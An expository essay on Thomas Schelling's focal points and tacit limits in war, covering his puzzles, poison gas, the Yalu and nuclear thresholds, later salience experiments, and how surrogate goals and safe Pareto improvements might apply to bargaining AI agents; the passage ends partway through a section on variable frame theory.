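# Focal points as limits on conflict, and whether they carry over to artificial agents

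## Tacit bargains, focal points and substitutes for conflict

Two commanders have armies in the same area. Without communicating, each must draw a line on a map and order his troops to occupy the ground up to it. Each wants as much land as he can get but also wants to avoid a battle. If the lines overlap, the troops meet and fight, and both sides lose out. A large gap between the lines is just as bad, because the puzzle assumes that unoccupied ground is unstable and certain to lead to a clash. The commanders avoid a battle only if their lines coincide or nearly coincide.

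The economist Thomas Schelling gave this puzzle to a few dozen people, and most drew their line along the river (*The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960). The puzzle appears in a chapter on limited war, first published as the article *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957). The chapter argues that enemies can restrain a war without negotiating, provided the limit is one that neither side can help noticing. A limit here is a line that both sides in a conflict refrain from crossing. It may be a physical line, such as a border, or it may rule out a class of weapon, such as poison gas or nuclear bombs. Artificial intelligence researchers have since taken up the idea, because computer programs may come to bargain with and threaten one another on behalf of people, firms or states.

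### Many equilibria on one map

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A game consists of players, the options open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of options. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

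Suppose both commanders draw their line along the river. If one of them moves his line forward, the lines overlap and the armies fight. If he moves it back, he leaves a gap and they still fight. As long as each commander would rather hold his side of the river than fight, neither has a reason to change his line, so the river is an equilibrium. But so is any other shared line that both sides prefer to a battle, whether it follows a ridge, a road or a random diagonal across the map, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't single out one of them.

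How hard such a problem is depends partly on how far the players' interests agree. Schelling illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains, out of touch, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. Let Holmes win a prize if they get off at different stations, and Moriarty win it if they get off at the same one. That is pure conflict: what one gains the other loses. Now let both win a prize for getting off at the same station, whichever it is. Their interests coincide completely, and they are playing a coordination game. Finally, let both gain by meeting, but Holmes gain more at one station and Moriarty more at another. This is a mixed-motive game, in which the parties gain by coordinating but prefer different ways of doing so. (Many later textbooks stretch "coordination game" to cover the mixed-motive case too. Schelling kept it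 for players whose interests are the same.)

The commanders are in a mixed-motive game. Each wants the line further forward, and each would still take a poor line over a battle.

### Why the payoffs do not settle it

A smaller game from the same book isolates the difficulty. Players A and B each choose heads or tails without communicating.

| | B chooses heads | B chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses heads** | A gets $3, B gets $2 | neither gets anything |
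| **A chooses tails** | neither gets anything | A gets $2, B gets $3 |

Both players choosing heads is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing tails, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. A prefers matching on heads and B prefers matching on tails, but each prefers either match to a mismatch.

A cannot work out from the table alone which side to choose. If both players go for the larger prize, A chooses heads and B chooses tails, and they get nothing. If both are generous and try to let the other have the larger prize, A chooses tails and B chooses heads, and again they get nothing. The two players' positions mirror each other exactly, so any definite advice that rests on the payoffs alone and treats the players alike will lead them to choose opposite sides of the coin.

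Choosing at random does not solve the players' problem either. The game has a third equilibrium, in which A chooses heads three times in five and B chooses heads two times in five. A then earns $1.20 on average from either heads (two fifths of $3) or tails (three fifths of $2), so A has no reason to change, and the same is true of B. But the players match only 12 times in 25. They would do slightly better if each tossed a fair coin, which would earn them an average of $1.25 each, still well short of the $2 that the less favoured player gets from a match.

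People do better than these odds. Most of the people to whom Schelling gave this game chose heads, including most of those in B's position, who would have gained more by matching on tails. The custom of putting heads before tails was enough to coordinate most players. Schelling concluded that game theorists were wrong to assume that the names of the options should make no difference to the outcome. Without the names, the players would have only the payoffs to go on, and the payoffs give them no way to settle on the same option.

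In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) observe that there is still no generally accepted procedure for choosing an action when a game has several equilibria. They say that some games have a single equilibrium that everyone would expect, but many do not.

### Focal points and tacit bargains

In this game, heads is a focal point, an option that each party expects the other to choose because it stands out to both. Salience is the property of standing out from the alternatives, which Schelling called prominence.

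A focal point depends on what each party expects the other to do. Suppose a husband and wife lose each other in a department store. It doesn't help the husband to work out where his wife would most like to be, because she will go where she expects him to go, and she knows he is guessing about her in the same way. They need a place so obvious that each can count on the other to find it obvious too.

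Focal points can make coordination much more likely than chance would. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who win a prize if they name the same whole number from 1 to 100. Random choice would succeed one time in a hundred, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. The paper formalizes this with a function that gives each equilibrium a salience score for a player, and defines the focal point as the equilibrium with the highest score. Under this definition, two players can be sure of reaching the same equilibrium only if they rank the equilibria and break ties in the same way, and game theory alone gives no reason to expect that they will.

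Where interests differ, a focal point also determines who gets what. Suppose two parachutists have landed apart, cannot communicate, and must meet quickly to be rescued. Both dislike walking. If the map shows one obvious meeting place, the parachutist who landed closer to it has a short walk and the other has a long one. The second may think a halfway point much fairer, but cannot propose it and so sets off. Schelling treated this as tacit bargaining, in which the parties reach an understanding through conduct and shared expectations, without making offers or explicitly agreeing. The result need not be fair, or what they would have agreed to if they could have talked. For example, two parachutists who land side by side without knowing it, a long way from the only house on the map, may both walk to the house.

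### Recognising a limit and keeping to it

Recognition means both parties single out the same limit or option. A limit has authority when each party keeps to it because they expect the other to do the same.

In the heads-or-tails game, there is little difference between recognising the focal point and having a reason to follow it, because once both players expect heads, a player who chooses tails gets nothing. The same is true of the map puzzle, where every overlap leads to a battle and the commanders cannot change their orders after the troops have left.

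Real wars have no such rules. A government may know exactly where the limit lies and still stand to gain by crossing it, if the enemy is slow to react or prefers to let the matter pass. Its restraint then depends on how it expects the enemy to respond. Suppose crossing brings a certain gain of 1, but the enemy may respond by dropping the limit altogether, which would mean a loss of 5 for the government that crossed. That government gains on average by crossing whenever the chance of that response is below one in five. Two governments can agree exactly where the limit lies and still judge that chance quite differently.

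Schelling thought a limit gets its authority from the two sides' expectations, not from the river or weapon to which those expectations attach. He thought a limit also gains authority when neither side is confident of finding another if this one fails. In an appendix on nuclear weapons, he proposed an exercise in which people separately write down a rule restricting the use of such weapons and win a prize if all their rules agree. He predicted that only simple rules, different in kind from the alternatives, would attract many people. But he did not claim that the exercise proves which limits have stability or authority. It tests whether people recognize the same limit, and separate evidence is needed to show whether a belligerent would keep to that limit while losing a battle with the forbidden weapon available.

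### Threats against a worthless token

A border or a ban on gas limits a war without ending it. Another approach is to try to replace the harm with something harmless. An old example is single combat between two champions instead of a battle between their armies. People who worry about threats between AI systems have proposed a newer version.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* illustrates surrogate goals with two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can demand her money by threatening to kill her. Alice therefore makes herself also care, very strongly, that nobody ever makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, just as she might have paid to save her life. But if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes a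 useless ball of metal and Alice stays alive.

The sphere is the object of a surrogate goal, which is a goal given to an agent so that threats target it instead of what the agent's principal (the person or body it acts for) really values. In the story, Alice is both agent and principal. Baumann doubted that humans could rewrite their own wishes like this and thought it more realistic for advanced AI systems. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Baumann named it in a 2017 post, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page kept by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems.

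Surrogate goals are one type of safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* uses "safe" to mean that this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained.

That independence matters because there are many equilibria. Suppose A and B may now talk in the heads-or-tails game, and somebody suggests that they toss one coin and both follow it. Each would get $2.50 on average. If A is convinced that without a deal they would both choose heads, A expects $3 and declines. If B is equally convinced about tails, B declines too. They then play the original game, act on their convictions, and get nothing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, make this point about Chicken, the game in which two drivers race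 towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. They add that a player has a motive to claim such a conviction without holding it. An SPI is meant to avoid this dispute by improving every outcome that the original game might have had, so the players don't have to agree on which one it would have been.

SPIs do not remove the need to coordinate, because agents may favour different SPIs and must then bargain over which to use. Baumann met a similar problem when asking how a whole population of agents would settle which token stands for which real goal. Agents would not naturally arrive at an arbitrary token such as platinum spheres of 42.82 centimetres. If they cannot communicate, Baumann wrote, they may need some kind of Schelling point, another name for a focal point.

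### Two questions about artificial agents

Large language models learn to predict how text continues, mostly from enormous amounts of human writing. People's habits of treating rivers as borders and saying "heads" before "tails" appear throughout that writing, so the models may pick up a human sense of what stands out. Many programs that act on people's behalf now use such models. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) have already tried to give surrogate goals to such agents in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*.

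Training on human data gives some reason to expect that agents will single out the same limits, and the same substitutes for conflict, as people do. But Aharon and colleagues warn against assuming that language models share the cultural and perceptual background that people rely on. They distinguish between a person and a model failing to coordinate because they find different things salient, and two models failing because they differ from each other. The second can happen even when each model is competent on its own.

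The other question is whether agents with no common culture, which had learned from different material or from no human material at all, could settle on the same limit. Schelling's respondents could draw on their shared familiarity with maps, coins and alphabets. Agents without that background would have to find something that stands out for other reasons, and each would need grounds to think that the others had found it too.

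Either sort of agent can recognize a focal point without treating it as binding, as governments can. A program might choose the river every time it is given the map puzzle, yet cross the river as soon as its instructions reward it for taking ground. To learn whether the program keeps to a limit, an experimenter has to test it in a situation where crossing that limit is rewarded.

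## Why Schelling thought limits in war must be differences of kind

Two governments that want to contain a war could choose from many limits. They could fight only on one side of a diagonal line, allow each other 850 gas shells a month, or use no bomb above a certain weight. They might settle on any of these through negotiation, but Schelling argued that nearly all such limits are out of reach without it. The governments could still reach a tacit bargain on "no gas", because it differs in kind from every rule that allows some gas, but not on 850 shells a month, which differs only in degree from 800 or 900.

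### From expectations to landmarks

Schelling's argument starts from bargaining in general, where there is usually a range of outcomes that both parties prefer to no agreement. In war, these outcomes are the restrained wars that both sides would rather fight than an unrestrained one. Anywhere in that range, at least one side would concede more to avoid having no agreement, and its opponent often knows this. A party that would take 40 per cent rather than nothing cannot hold out for 45 by pointing to its own interests, because it would also take 44 rather than nothing.

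Each party therefore decides what to insist on by guessing what the other will accept, while the other does the same. The bargaining can end only at a point from which neither expects the other to retreat.

The conclusion rests mostly on the claim that expectations tend not to settle on a point that differs from its neighbours only in degree. A party that refuses to concede more needs a reason for stopping where it does, and almost any reason it can give for 45 per cent applies equally well to 44. Its opponent can see that and keeps pushing. If the party stops at an equal split, a river or the terms of the last agreement, it at least has an answer when someone asks why it stopped there. That answer may only be "If not here, where?", and it need not have anything to do with fairness or military advantage.

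In war, it is also hard to make a proposal at all. Schelling (1966), in *Arms and Influence*, asked the reader to imagine an enemy who sticks a pin in a map wherever a bomb has fallen. If all the pins lie south of the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, the enemy will see the river as the limit, even if the bombing has reached it at only a few points. If the bombers have instead kept south of an arbitrary wavy line that isn't on the enemy's map, he will see a puzzling scatter of pins. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces further passages from the same chapter, in which Schelling concluded more generally that bargaining by deeds leaves little room for detail. Each side has to show its proposal in the pattern of its actions, so the pattern must be simple.

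The enemy is supposed to be able to tell where a limit of kind is, and to have some reason to believe that the other side will stop there. Schelling had much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

### What the questionnaires found

Schelling's evidence came from puzzles he gave to what he called an unscientific sample, usually a few dozen people or fewer. In one, two people each wrote down a claim to part of $100. If the claims added up to no more than $100, each person got what they had claimed. Otherwise, both got nothing. Claims of $70 and $30 would also have worked, but 36 of the 40 people claimed exactly $50. Two of the remaining four claimed $49 and $49.99.

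In the map puzzle with the two commanders, the fifteen people who avoided the river drew 14 different lines. Eight of them commanded one army and seven the other, and in 55 of the 56 possible pairs of opponents, the armies would have fought. Some of the lines may well have been fairer than the river, but a fairer line did not help a commander whose opponent had drawn a different one.

For a meeting place, being the only one of its kind mattered more than being noticeable. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 parachutists who chose the house all met, while the 4 who chose crossroads each went to a different one. When the map had many houses and a single crossroads, most people went to the crossroads. Schelling gave the same explanation for the commanders' neglect of roads. They had no way of telling which road to use, even though a road can serve as a border as well as a river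 can, and having several to choose from might have allowed a less arbitrary division.

Numbers worked similarly. People who were asked to name a positive number tended to say 3, 7, 13, 100 or 1. When they had to name the same number as everyone else, the most common answer was 1, given by two-fifths of them. It is easier to agree on than a favourite number because only one number can be the smallest.

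In another puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to pay $25 in tax between them, and each wrote down a share without consulting the other. If the shares fell short of $25, each had to pay the full $25. Seven of the ten people with the lower income and five of the six with the higher one chose a split of $10 and $15, in proportion to income. There is only one proportional split, whereas an argument for charging the richer person more could support endless different splits. Schelling then added details of family size, spending habits and so on, and most people in both positions went back to splitting the tax equally. The added details could have justified so many refined formulas that people fell back on a cruder one.

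These were small, informal samples, and the battles and taxes were hypothetical, but the results are consistent with each other. When people lose everything unless their choices match, they look for an option with no close alternatives, and those who look for something subtler mostly fail to match.

### Why 50 per cent can hold and 49 cannot

In the puzzles each person chose once. Bargainers and armies usually give ground in stages, and each retreat affects what the opponent expects next.

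Suppose someone who has been demanding 60 per cent comes down to 50. Schelling thought that this person could make a stand there, but that one who came down to 49 would look as if he had started to slide. The difference in money is small, but the opponent would draw very different conclusions from the two offers. A bargainer who stops at 50 has given up the claim to more than half, so the opponent can see both why he retreated and where the retreat ends. A bargainer at 49 has gone past the obvious stopping place, and nothing about 49 suggests that he would refuse 48 or 45.

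A small concession can therefore be harder to make than a large one. Someone who has long held out for 50 per cent is unlikely to settle for 47, because giving up the three points may lead the other party to expect a collapse. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, an online essay on the book, gives the similar example of a person who demands at least 52.3 per cent of a pie and would have to explain why that figure is better than 51 or 55. Schelling also thought more people managed to give up cigarettes altogether than to keep to a few a day, because a smoker who has allowed himself one has no particular reason to refuse the next.

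Troops who have retreated to a river are in the same position as the bargainer at 50 per cent. Both armies can expect them to make a stand there, and neither would expect one anywhere further back. The river also helps the advancing army, which can push the enemy back that far without seeming to want everything. This matters because an enemy who expects an unlimited advance has little reason to stop fighting.

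Schelling admitted that this account of retreats would be vague and "somewhat mystical" without the puzzles behind it. The puzzles showed that two people can independently form the same expectation and that details such as a river can guide them to it. His case about retreating armies is therefore an argument by analogy. Unlike a retreating army, the respondents who chose the river could not reconsider afterwards.

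### Gas, rivers and the water's edge

Schelling applied the argument to the wars of his own time, though whether it correctly explains why governments held back is a separate, historical question. His simplest case was poison gas, which the main belligerents of the Second World War kept off the battlefield. A rule allowing some gas would have had to specify how much, where and when. Governments might have permitted it only against soldiers, only in defence, only in projectiles or only after a warning. Schelling granted that some of these rules made sense and that many might have been more impartial between the two sides, but each government could only guess which one the other had in mind. If one side used gas in defence, believing the rules allowed it, and the other took this as the end of all restraint, they might not get a second chance to find a limit. A rule of "no gas" avoided this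 problem because it had no variants to confuse. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed chemical weapons, but Schelling thought it gave governments only an agreement they could choose to keep, with retaliation by gas as the penalty for breaking it.

In the Korean War, the Yalu stood out as a limit because it was both a river and a national border. An airfield just north of it differed little militarily from one just south of it. Yet a single raid across the Yalu would have led the Chinese to expect more raids the next day, whereas months of bombing up to the river led them to expect the bombers to keep stopping there.

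The Korean War reached a stalemate around the 38th parallel, a line of latitude that follows no physical feature. Schelling argued that lines of latitude are on everybody's map, so they are available when people need an arbitrary line. The main alternative was the "waist", the narrow part of the peninsula further north. A line there would have been shorter and so easier to defend, and an army that advanced to it would not necessarily have seemed to be planning to go further.

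The 38th parallel shows that a point on a continuous scale can still be a limit different in kind, if custom has marked it out. The ground there is much like the ground a mile away. The line stands out because people on both sides already have a name for it and know that the others do.

The strait between Formosa (now usually called Taiwan) and mainland China separated the Nationalist government from the Communist one. Water makes an attack harder, but Schelling thought the island's being a single unit mattered just as much. If the Nationalists had given up part of the island, or kept part of the mainland, he would have expected the line to be unstable. Advances on land differ only in degree, but everyone would recognize an attack across the strait as the end of the understanding.

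Schelling applied the same reasoning to who takes part in a war. The United States sent equipment but no troops to support the French war in Indochina. He thought the United States could have added air support and still shown that it intended to go no further, but that if it had sent a limited number of ground troops, nobody would have believed it would stop at that number. Similarly, if China had put two divisions into Korea, the Americans would have had no reason to suppose that it would hold back a third if that could make a difference.

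### Small nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons were a harder case for the argument because engineers were removing the physical gap between nuclear and conventional weapons. By the late 1950s they had designed nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use, and the weakest nuclear explosions overlapped in force with the largest conventional ones. Some strategists concluded that a small, accurate nuclear weapon was simply another form of artillery.

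Schelling accepted their physics but objected that they had studied what the weapons do to a target, which does not explain how enemies come to share a limit. He also thought the new variety of weapons made an intermediate limit harder to find. When nuclear weapons come in every size, with many means of delivery and many possible targets, a government can draw a line anywhere and has no special reason to choose one place over another. Only a rule of using none avoids this problem. A limit of ten weapons could just as easily be eleven, and a government that makes an exception for one target of unique importance, such as a bridge over the Yalu, will soon find a second that is nearly as important.

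The remaining distinction is one of custom. Bows and arrows also kill people, but everybody expects armies to use them whenever they are useful. By 1960, people shared an expectation that armies might not use nuclear weapons even where they would help. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1964 that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". Schelling agreed that nuclear weapons were different, but said that convention was what made them so.

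### Where the authority comes from

A border is a matter of law, unlike a ban on small nuclear weapons, but Schelling thought this made little difference during a war. No law forces a government to treat a modest crossing of its border as a dramatic change in the fighting. He called such limits "legalistic" rather than legal, and thought their authority came from how each side expects the other to respond.

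If Western troops pushed a few miles into the Soviet Union, Soviet commanders could respond only locally. But there is no obvious stopping place further in, so a purely local response would concede that Soviet territory was open to a gradually expanding war. The commanders would therefore have a reason to respond out of all proportion to the few miles lost. Western leaders can work this out in advance, which gives them a reason to stop at the border. Even if the ground just inside it may be worthless, crossing would destroy the enemy's belief that they will stop somewhere.

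The economist Roger Myerson gives a small model of how restraint can enforce itself. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, has two players meet twice and choose each time between a friendly and an aggressive act. The payoffs differ between the meetings:

| | First meeting | Second meeting |
|---|---|---|
| **Both friendly** | 3 each | 5 each |
| **One aggressive, one friendly** | 5 to the aggressor, 0 to the other | 4 to the aggressor, 0 to the other |
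| **Both aggressive** | 2 each | 2 each |

If the first meeting were the only one, aggression would be each player's better choice whatever the other did. The second meeting has two equilibria, a good one in which both are friendly and a bad one in which both are aggressive. If both players follow the rule of being friendly until somebody is aggressive, and aggressive from then on, each earns 3 and then 5, a total of 8. A player who attacks at the first meeting while the other follows the rule earns 5 and then 2, a total of 7. Each player therefore stays friendly at the first meeting, because an attack would lead to the bad equilibrium at the second.

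Myerson used this example to explain how a relationship can make promises credible. He read Schelling's chapter on limited war in a similar way, with each side stopping at a recognised line to avoid creating expectations of a wider conflict. The players in the model have only two possible acts, so each knows whether the other has been aggressive. In a war there are many gradations between restraint and attack, and the model doesn't specify which of them should count as breaking the peace. Schelling's requirement that a limit differ in kind gives both sides a way to tell. Without it, one side might break the rule unintentionally, or break it on purpose and pass the act off as more of the same.

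### The prize exercise

Schelling's argument risks being circular. If the 38th parallel can count as a difference in kind, it may seem that any limit that holds can too, and then the theory could never be wrong.

Schelling's prize exercise offers a way to identify the limits before anyone has fought over them. People separately write a rule for nuclear weapons and win if all the rules match. The rules can be as detailed as the participants like, and can cover the size of the weapons, the rate of use, who may use them, whether the use is offensive or defensive, whether cities are exempt, and whether there must be a warning. Participants may also write "no limits at all" or "no nuclear weapons". Nobody wins by writing a wise or humane rule that the others did not write.

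Schelling predicted that only simple rules would attract many people, but he gave no results to support this. His thought experiment still gives "simple" and "different in kind" a testable meaning, because someone could check whether a rule attracts matching answers.

Schelling did not take matching answers in the exercise as proof that a limit would hold, because the participants lose nothing by the rule they write and are never tempted to break it. They could even all agree on "no limits at all", which is as simple and unique as "no nuclear weapons". On Schelling's account, a difference in kind may be necessary for a tacit limit, but it is not enough.

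### When the limit favours one side

Schelling acknowledged that the features that make a limit easy to find have no connection with fairness. In his heads-or-tails game, A gets $3 and B gets $2 if both choose heads, the amounts are reversed if both choose tails, and neither gets anything if their choices differ. In Schelling's sample, 16 of 22 people in A's position chose heads, as did 15 of 22 in B's. If each A is paired with each B, about 58 per cent of the pairs match, and A earns $1.66 on average while B earns $1.25. B would also have averaged $1.25 if both players had tossed coins, so all the gain from the custom of putting heads first went to A.

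Schelling answered that B could do no better than to choose heads. Because most A's chose heads, a B who did the same could expect $1.45, while one who chose tails could expect 82 cents. B may resent the custom but cannot replace it without talking to A.

That answer is sound for the game, where players who fail to match always get nothing. It is weaker for war, where the disadvantaged side can cross the limit and may end up better off. Schelling wrote that governments might accept a limited defeat rather than be the first to break the rules, because they could not be sure of finding new rules in time, but that depends on how bad the defeat is. In a passage that Isegoria reproduces, he wrote that he thought China entered the Korean War mainly because it needed to keep the Americans from conquering all of Korea, and not in reply to any American breach. "No Chinese" was a very clear limit,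 but on his account it held only until China had a strong enough reason to cross it.

### Setting the stage

If parties tend to settle on the most conspicuous outcome, a clever party will try to determine which outcome that is. Schelling thought this showed that bargaining skill often lies in the preparations rather than the talks.

A committee that has to divide up costs, for example, will argue differently if its instructions refer to "dues" rather than "taxes". The discussion also depends on whether its staff supply figures for national income or for the balance of payments, and on which earlier negotiations its members attended. During the Second World War, governments considered many formulas for sharing the cost of the new United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration. They settled on 1 per cent of gross national product, which was about the simplest formula possible and also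 the one the United States preferred.

An outsider can have the same power. In another of the puzzles, one person had lost $16 and another had found it, and they could keep the money only if their separate claims were compatible. A mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, then left. All 15 people who were given the puzzle claimed exactly those amounts, though the mediator had no means of enforcing them. (Schelling thought that a party to the conflict could sometimes do the mediator's job with a one-sided announcement.)

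A party that cannot make its own preferred outcome stand out can try to make its opponent's less obvious by introducing more definitions and facts, as Schelling did with the tax puzzle. This is riskier in a war than in a committee, because if one side obscures a limit it dislikes, there may be no other limit to replace it.

The possibility of manipulation narrows the argument. A limit may look like a fact about the terrain or the weapons because one side has worked for years to make it look that way. But once the limit is established, it also constrains the side that promoted it. A government that has persuaded the world that nuclear weapons are different in kind from other weapons will find it harder to use one itself.

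### Erosion by small steps

An opponent who is afraid to break a limit openly may try to wear it away in small steps, like slices cut from a salami, which is why these are called salami tactics. Anne-Marie Slaughter's introduction to the 2020 edition of *Arms and Influence* retells Schelling's example of a child whose parent has told him not to go in the water. The child puts his feet in and points out that he is not really "in". The parent lets it pass, and is soon calling to him not to swim out of sight.

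The example is awkward for the view that differences of kind are stable, because a limit can mark a difference of kind and still have borderline cases. "Don't go in the water" sounds like an all-or-nothing rule, but the child starts with a borderline case, and each step after that hardly seems worth making a scene over.

Schelling's best defence is to choose limits that nobody can begin to cross unnoticed. Even a small nuclear explosion is clearly nuclear, whereas someone told not to swim can wet their feet and argue that they aren't swimming. He also thought that the first breach weakens a limit most, since using a forbidden weapon a second time takes less nerve and surprises nobody. The main inhibition on nuclear weapons might disappear the first time a government used one in a limited war. If that happened in defence of Quemoy, a small island that the Nationalists held off the Chinese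 coast, Schelling thought that the government should worry less about Quemoy than about the precedent. He compared this to a boy pulling a knife on a teacher during an argument, when the teacher has to deal with the knife whatever the argument was about.

But Schelling thought a government could also erode the nuclear limit without using a nuclear weapon in war. It could use nuclear explosives for large earth-moving projects, set off real weapons in friendly countries to train their troops to survive them, or persistently talk about nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons. He thought such acts could weaken the distinction between nuclear and other weapons, but could not readily destroy it. A government could strengthen the limit by negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, or merely by discussing one at length. This all follows from his view that a limit gets its authority from people's expectations,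 because anything that changes those expectations changes the limit, even if the border or the weapon stays the same.

When people stop expecting a limit to hold, their expectations may not settle again short of the extreme. Schelling's example was a residential area in the segregated United States of the 1950s, where white residents left because each expected the others to leave. No mixture of 10, 30 or 60 per cent stood out as a point where the change would stop, so it continued until they had all left. The reasoning that explains why "no gas" works as a limit also implies that, once one gas shell has been fired, the two sides have little basis for expecting any other limit on gas to hold.

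Governments can prepare for that by thinking about fallback limits. In 1962 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed that even in a major nuclear war each side might attack military targets and spare the other's cities. *Arms and Influence* treats the proposal seriously, as Isegoria's excerpts show. But the proposal is in tension with the claim that both sides have more reason to respect a limit when neither is confident of finding another. A government has less to fear from crossing the first line if it believes that a fallback will hold. Schelling had already noticed a version of this problem when he suggested that the Soviet Union might refuse to discuss limits in advance, because American leaders would be readier to start a nuclear war if they thought they could contain it.

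### Restraint by degree

Schelling's later work contains an apparent exception to his rule. In 1965 the United States was limiting the pace and quantity of its bombing of North Vietnam, and the threat was how much more it could do. In the excerpts that Isegoria collected, Schelling treats this as a distinct type of limited war, in which one side inflicts pain gradually to make the other comply.

The bombing campaign was also one-sided. North Vietnam could not bomb the United States in return, so the Americans could adjust the level of violence without needing anyone else to recognise where they had set it. Schelling said that the campaign did not show what would happen if both sides could bomb each other. His argument for differences of kind applies to limits that two sides must find together without negotiating.

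Written agreements can set limits that are not differences of kind. Schelling thought that negotiators with enough time and lawyers could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. A detailed code can even serve enemies who have stopped communicating, provided that it was written beforehand. The conventions that governments followed to a remarkable extent in the Second World War covered details such as how to mark the roof of a hospital. No two belligerents would have arrived at those rules independently, but they could both follow them because each knew that the other had the same text.

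## What makes an option stand out to two people at once

Most of Schelling's respondents drew their line along the river and called heads, but their answers don't show how they decided. One person may have said heads because the word came to mind first. Another may have guessed that it would come to the other player's mind, and a third may have looked for a rule that both players could follow. These methods lead to the same answer in easy cases, but they can lead to different answers when different options come to mind for each player or when one player loses by going along.

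Economists have since repeated and extended Schelling's puzzles in laboratories, usually with money at stake. People are very good at matching when matching is all they want, but much worse when each prefers a different match, which is generally the case between enemies.

### Impulse, guess and rule

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguished three kinds of salience. An option has primary salience for a person if it comes to mind, perhaps because they like it. It has secondary salience if the person expects it to come to the other player's mind. It has Schelling salience if it is picked out by a rule that would lead both players to choose the same option if they both followed it.

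Suppose two people each see a list of three famous beach resorts and one small inland town. If asked to name a place, each will probably name a resort they would like to visit. If asked to guess what another person named, they will probably guess the most popular resort. But if they have to name the same place and can't tell which resort is most popular, they can both follow the rule "choose the odd one out" and name the inland town. Hardly anyone would have named it on impulse or expected anyone else to. Schelling's respondents did something similar when they chose 1 instead of their favourite numbers.

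To compare such results, researchers need a measure of how well a group coordinates. The coordination index is the chance that two people drawn at random from the group gave the same answer. If N people answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, then

CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The numerator is the number of matching pairs and the denominator is the number of possible pairs, with each pair counted twice in both. If six of ten people choose the first of three options, three choose the second and one chooses the third, the index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9), or 0.4. People choosing at random would match about a third of the time. Aharon and colleagues also multiply the index by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1 for any number of options. The ten people in this example score 1.2 on that scale.

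### Guessing about guesses, or thinking as a team

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy theories start with a level-0 player, who impulsively picks whatever appeals to them. A level-1 player expects the others to be at level 0 and makes the best reply to that, a level-2 player replies to the levels below, and so on for a few steps. In a matching game, the best reply is to copy the other player, so players at every higher level choose what they think level-0 players would pick.

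The rival theory is team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", looks for the combination of choices that is best for the players together, and then does their own part in it. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* that Schelling explicitly rejected the first sort of explanation, and that team reasoning formalizes the one he preferred.

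The two theories are hard to tell apart because an option that strikes one person immediately will often strike the other too, but some games separate them. Suppose two players can match on any of three unlabelled options. Two of the options pay $10 each and the third pays $9 each. A level-0 player goes for $10, so a level-1 player does the same, and they match about half the time, for an average of $5. A player who chose $9 while the other chose $10 would earn nothing, so nobody at any higher level has a reason to try it. A team reasoner notices that the two $10 options are indistinguishable, while only one option pays $9. If both players see this, they get $9 every time.

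Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested the theories in Amsterdam and Nottingham using lists of answers and three sets of instructions. Some participants simply picked an answer, others guessed what a randomly paired participant would pick, and others tried to coordinate with a partner who was also trying to coordinate. The coordinators' favourite answers should also be popular with the pickers or the guessers if the level theories are right, but may be unpopular with both groups, like the inland town, if team reasoning is right.

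The Amsterdam results strongly supported team reasoning, while the Nottingham results supported cognitive hierarchy theory. When Aharon and colleagues later sorted the Amsterdam answers by type, they found that people gave similar types of answer when picking and guessing, but switched to another type when coordinating, and matched more often. Bardsley and colleagues, who also looked at questionnaires, concluded that how people reason depends on the context of the decision. This makes it harder to predict where two commanders will stop, because a limit that comes readily to mind may differ from one that a sensible rule would select, and people in similar laboratories have chosen in both ways.

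Some successful matching also has a simpler explanation. A player with no idea what the other will do might treat the other's possible choices as equally likely and pick the option with the best average payoff. If matching on one option pays $10 and matching on the other pays $5, two such players will both choose the first without thinking about each other. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, designed games in which this method and team reasoning lead to different choices, and their results were inconsistent with the simpler explanation.

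### Noticing different things

Team reasoners can use only the rules they can formulate, and those depend on what they notice. This is the central idea of the economist Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory. A frame is the set of descriptions, such as colour or shape, under which a player sees the options. *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (Bacharach and Bernasconi, 1997) explains that people play rationally in the theory, but perception and other non-rational traits determine which game they are playing. The paper's experiment confirmed most of the theory's claims.

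Two people see ten wooden blocks, three yellow and seven red, and win a prize if they choose the same block. If they choose at random, they will succeed one time in ten. Everybody notices the colours, so both players could follow the rule "choose a yellow block", which succeeds one time in three. The rule "choose a red block" would succeed only one time in seven.

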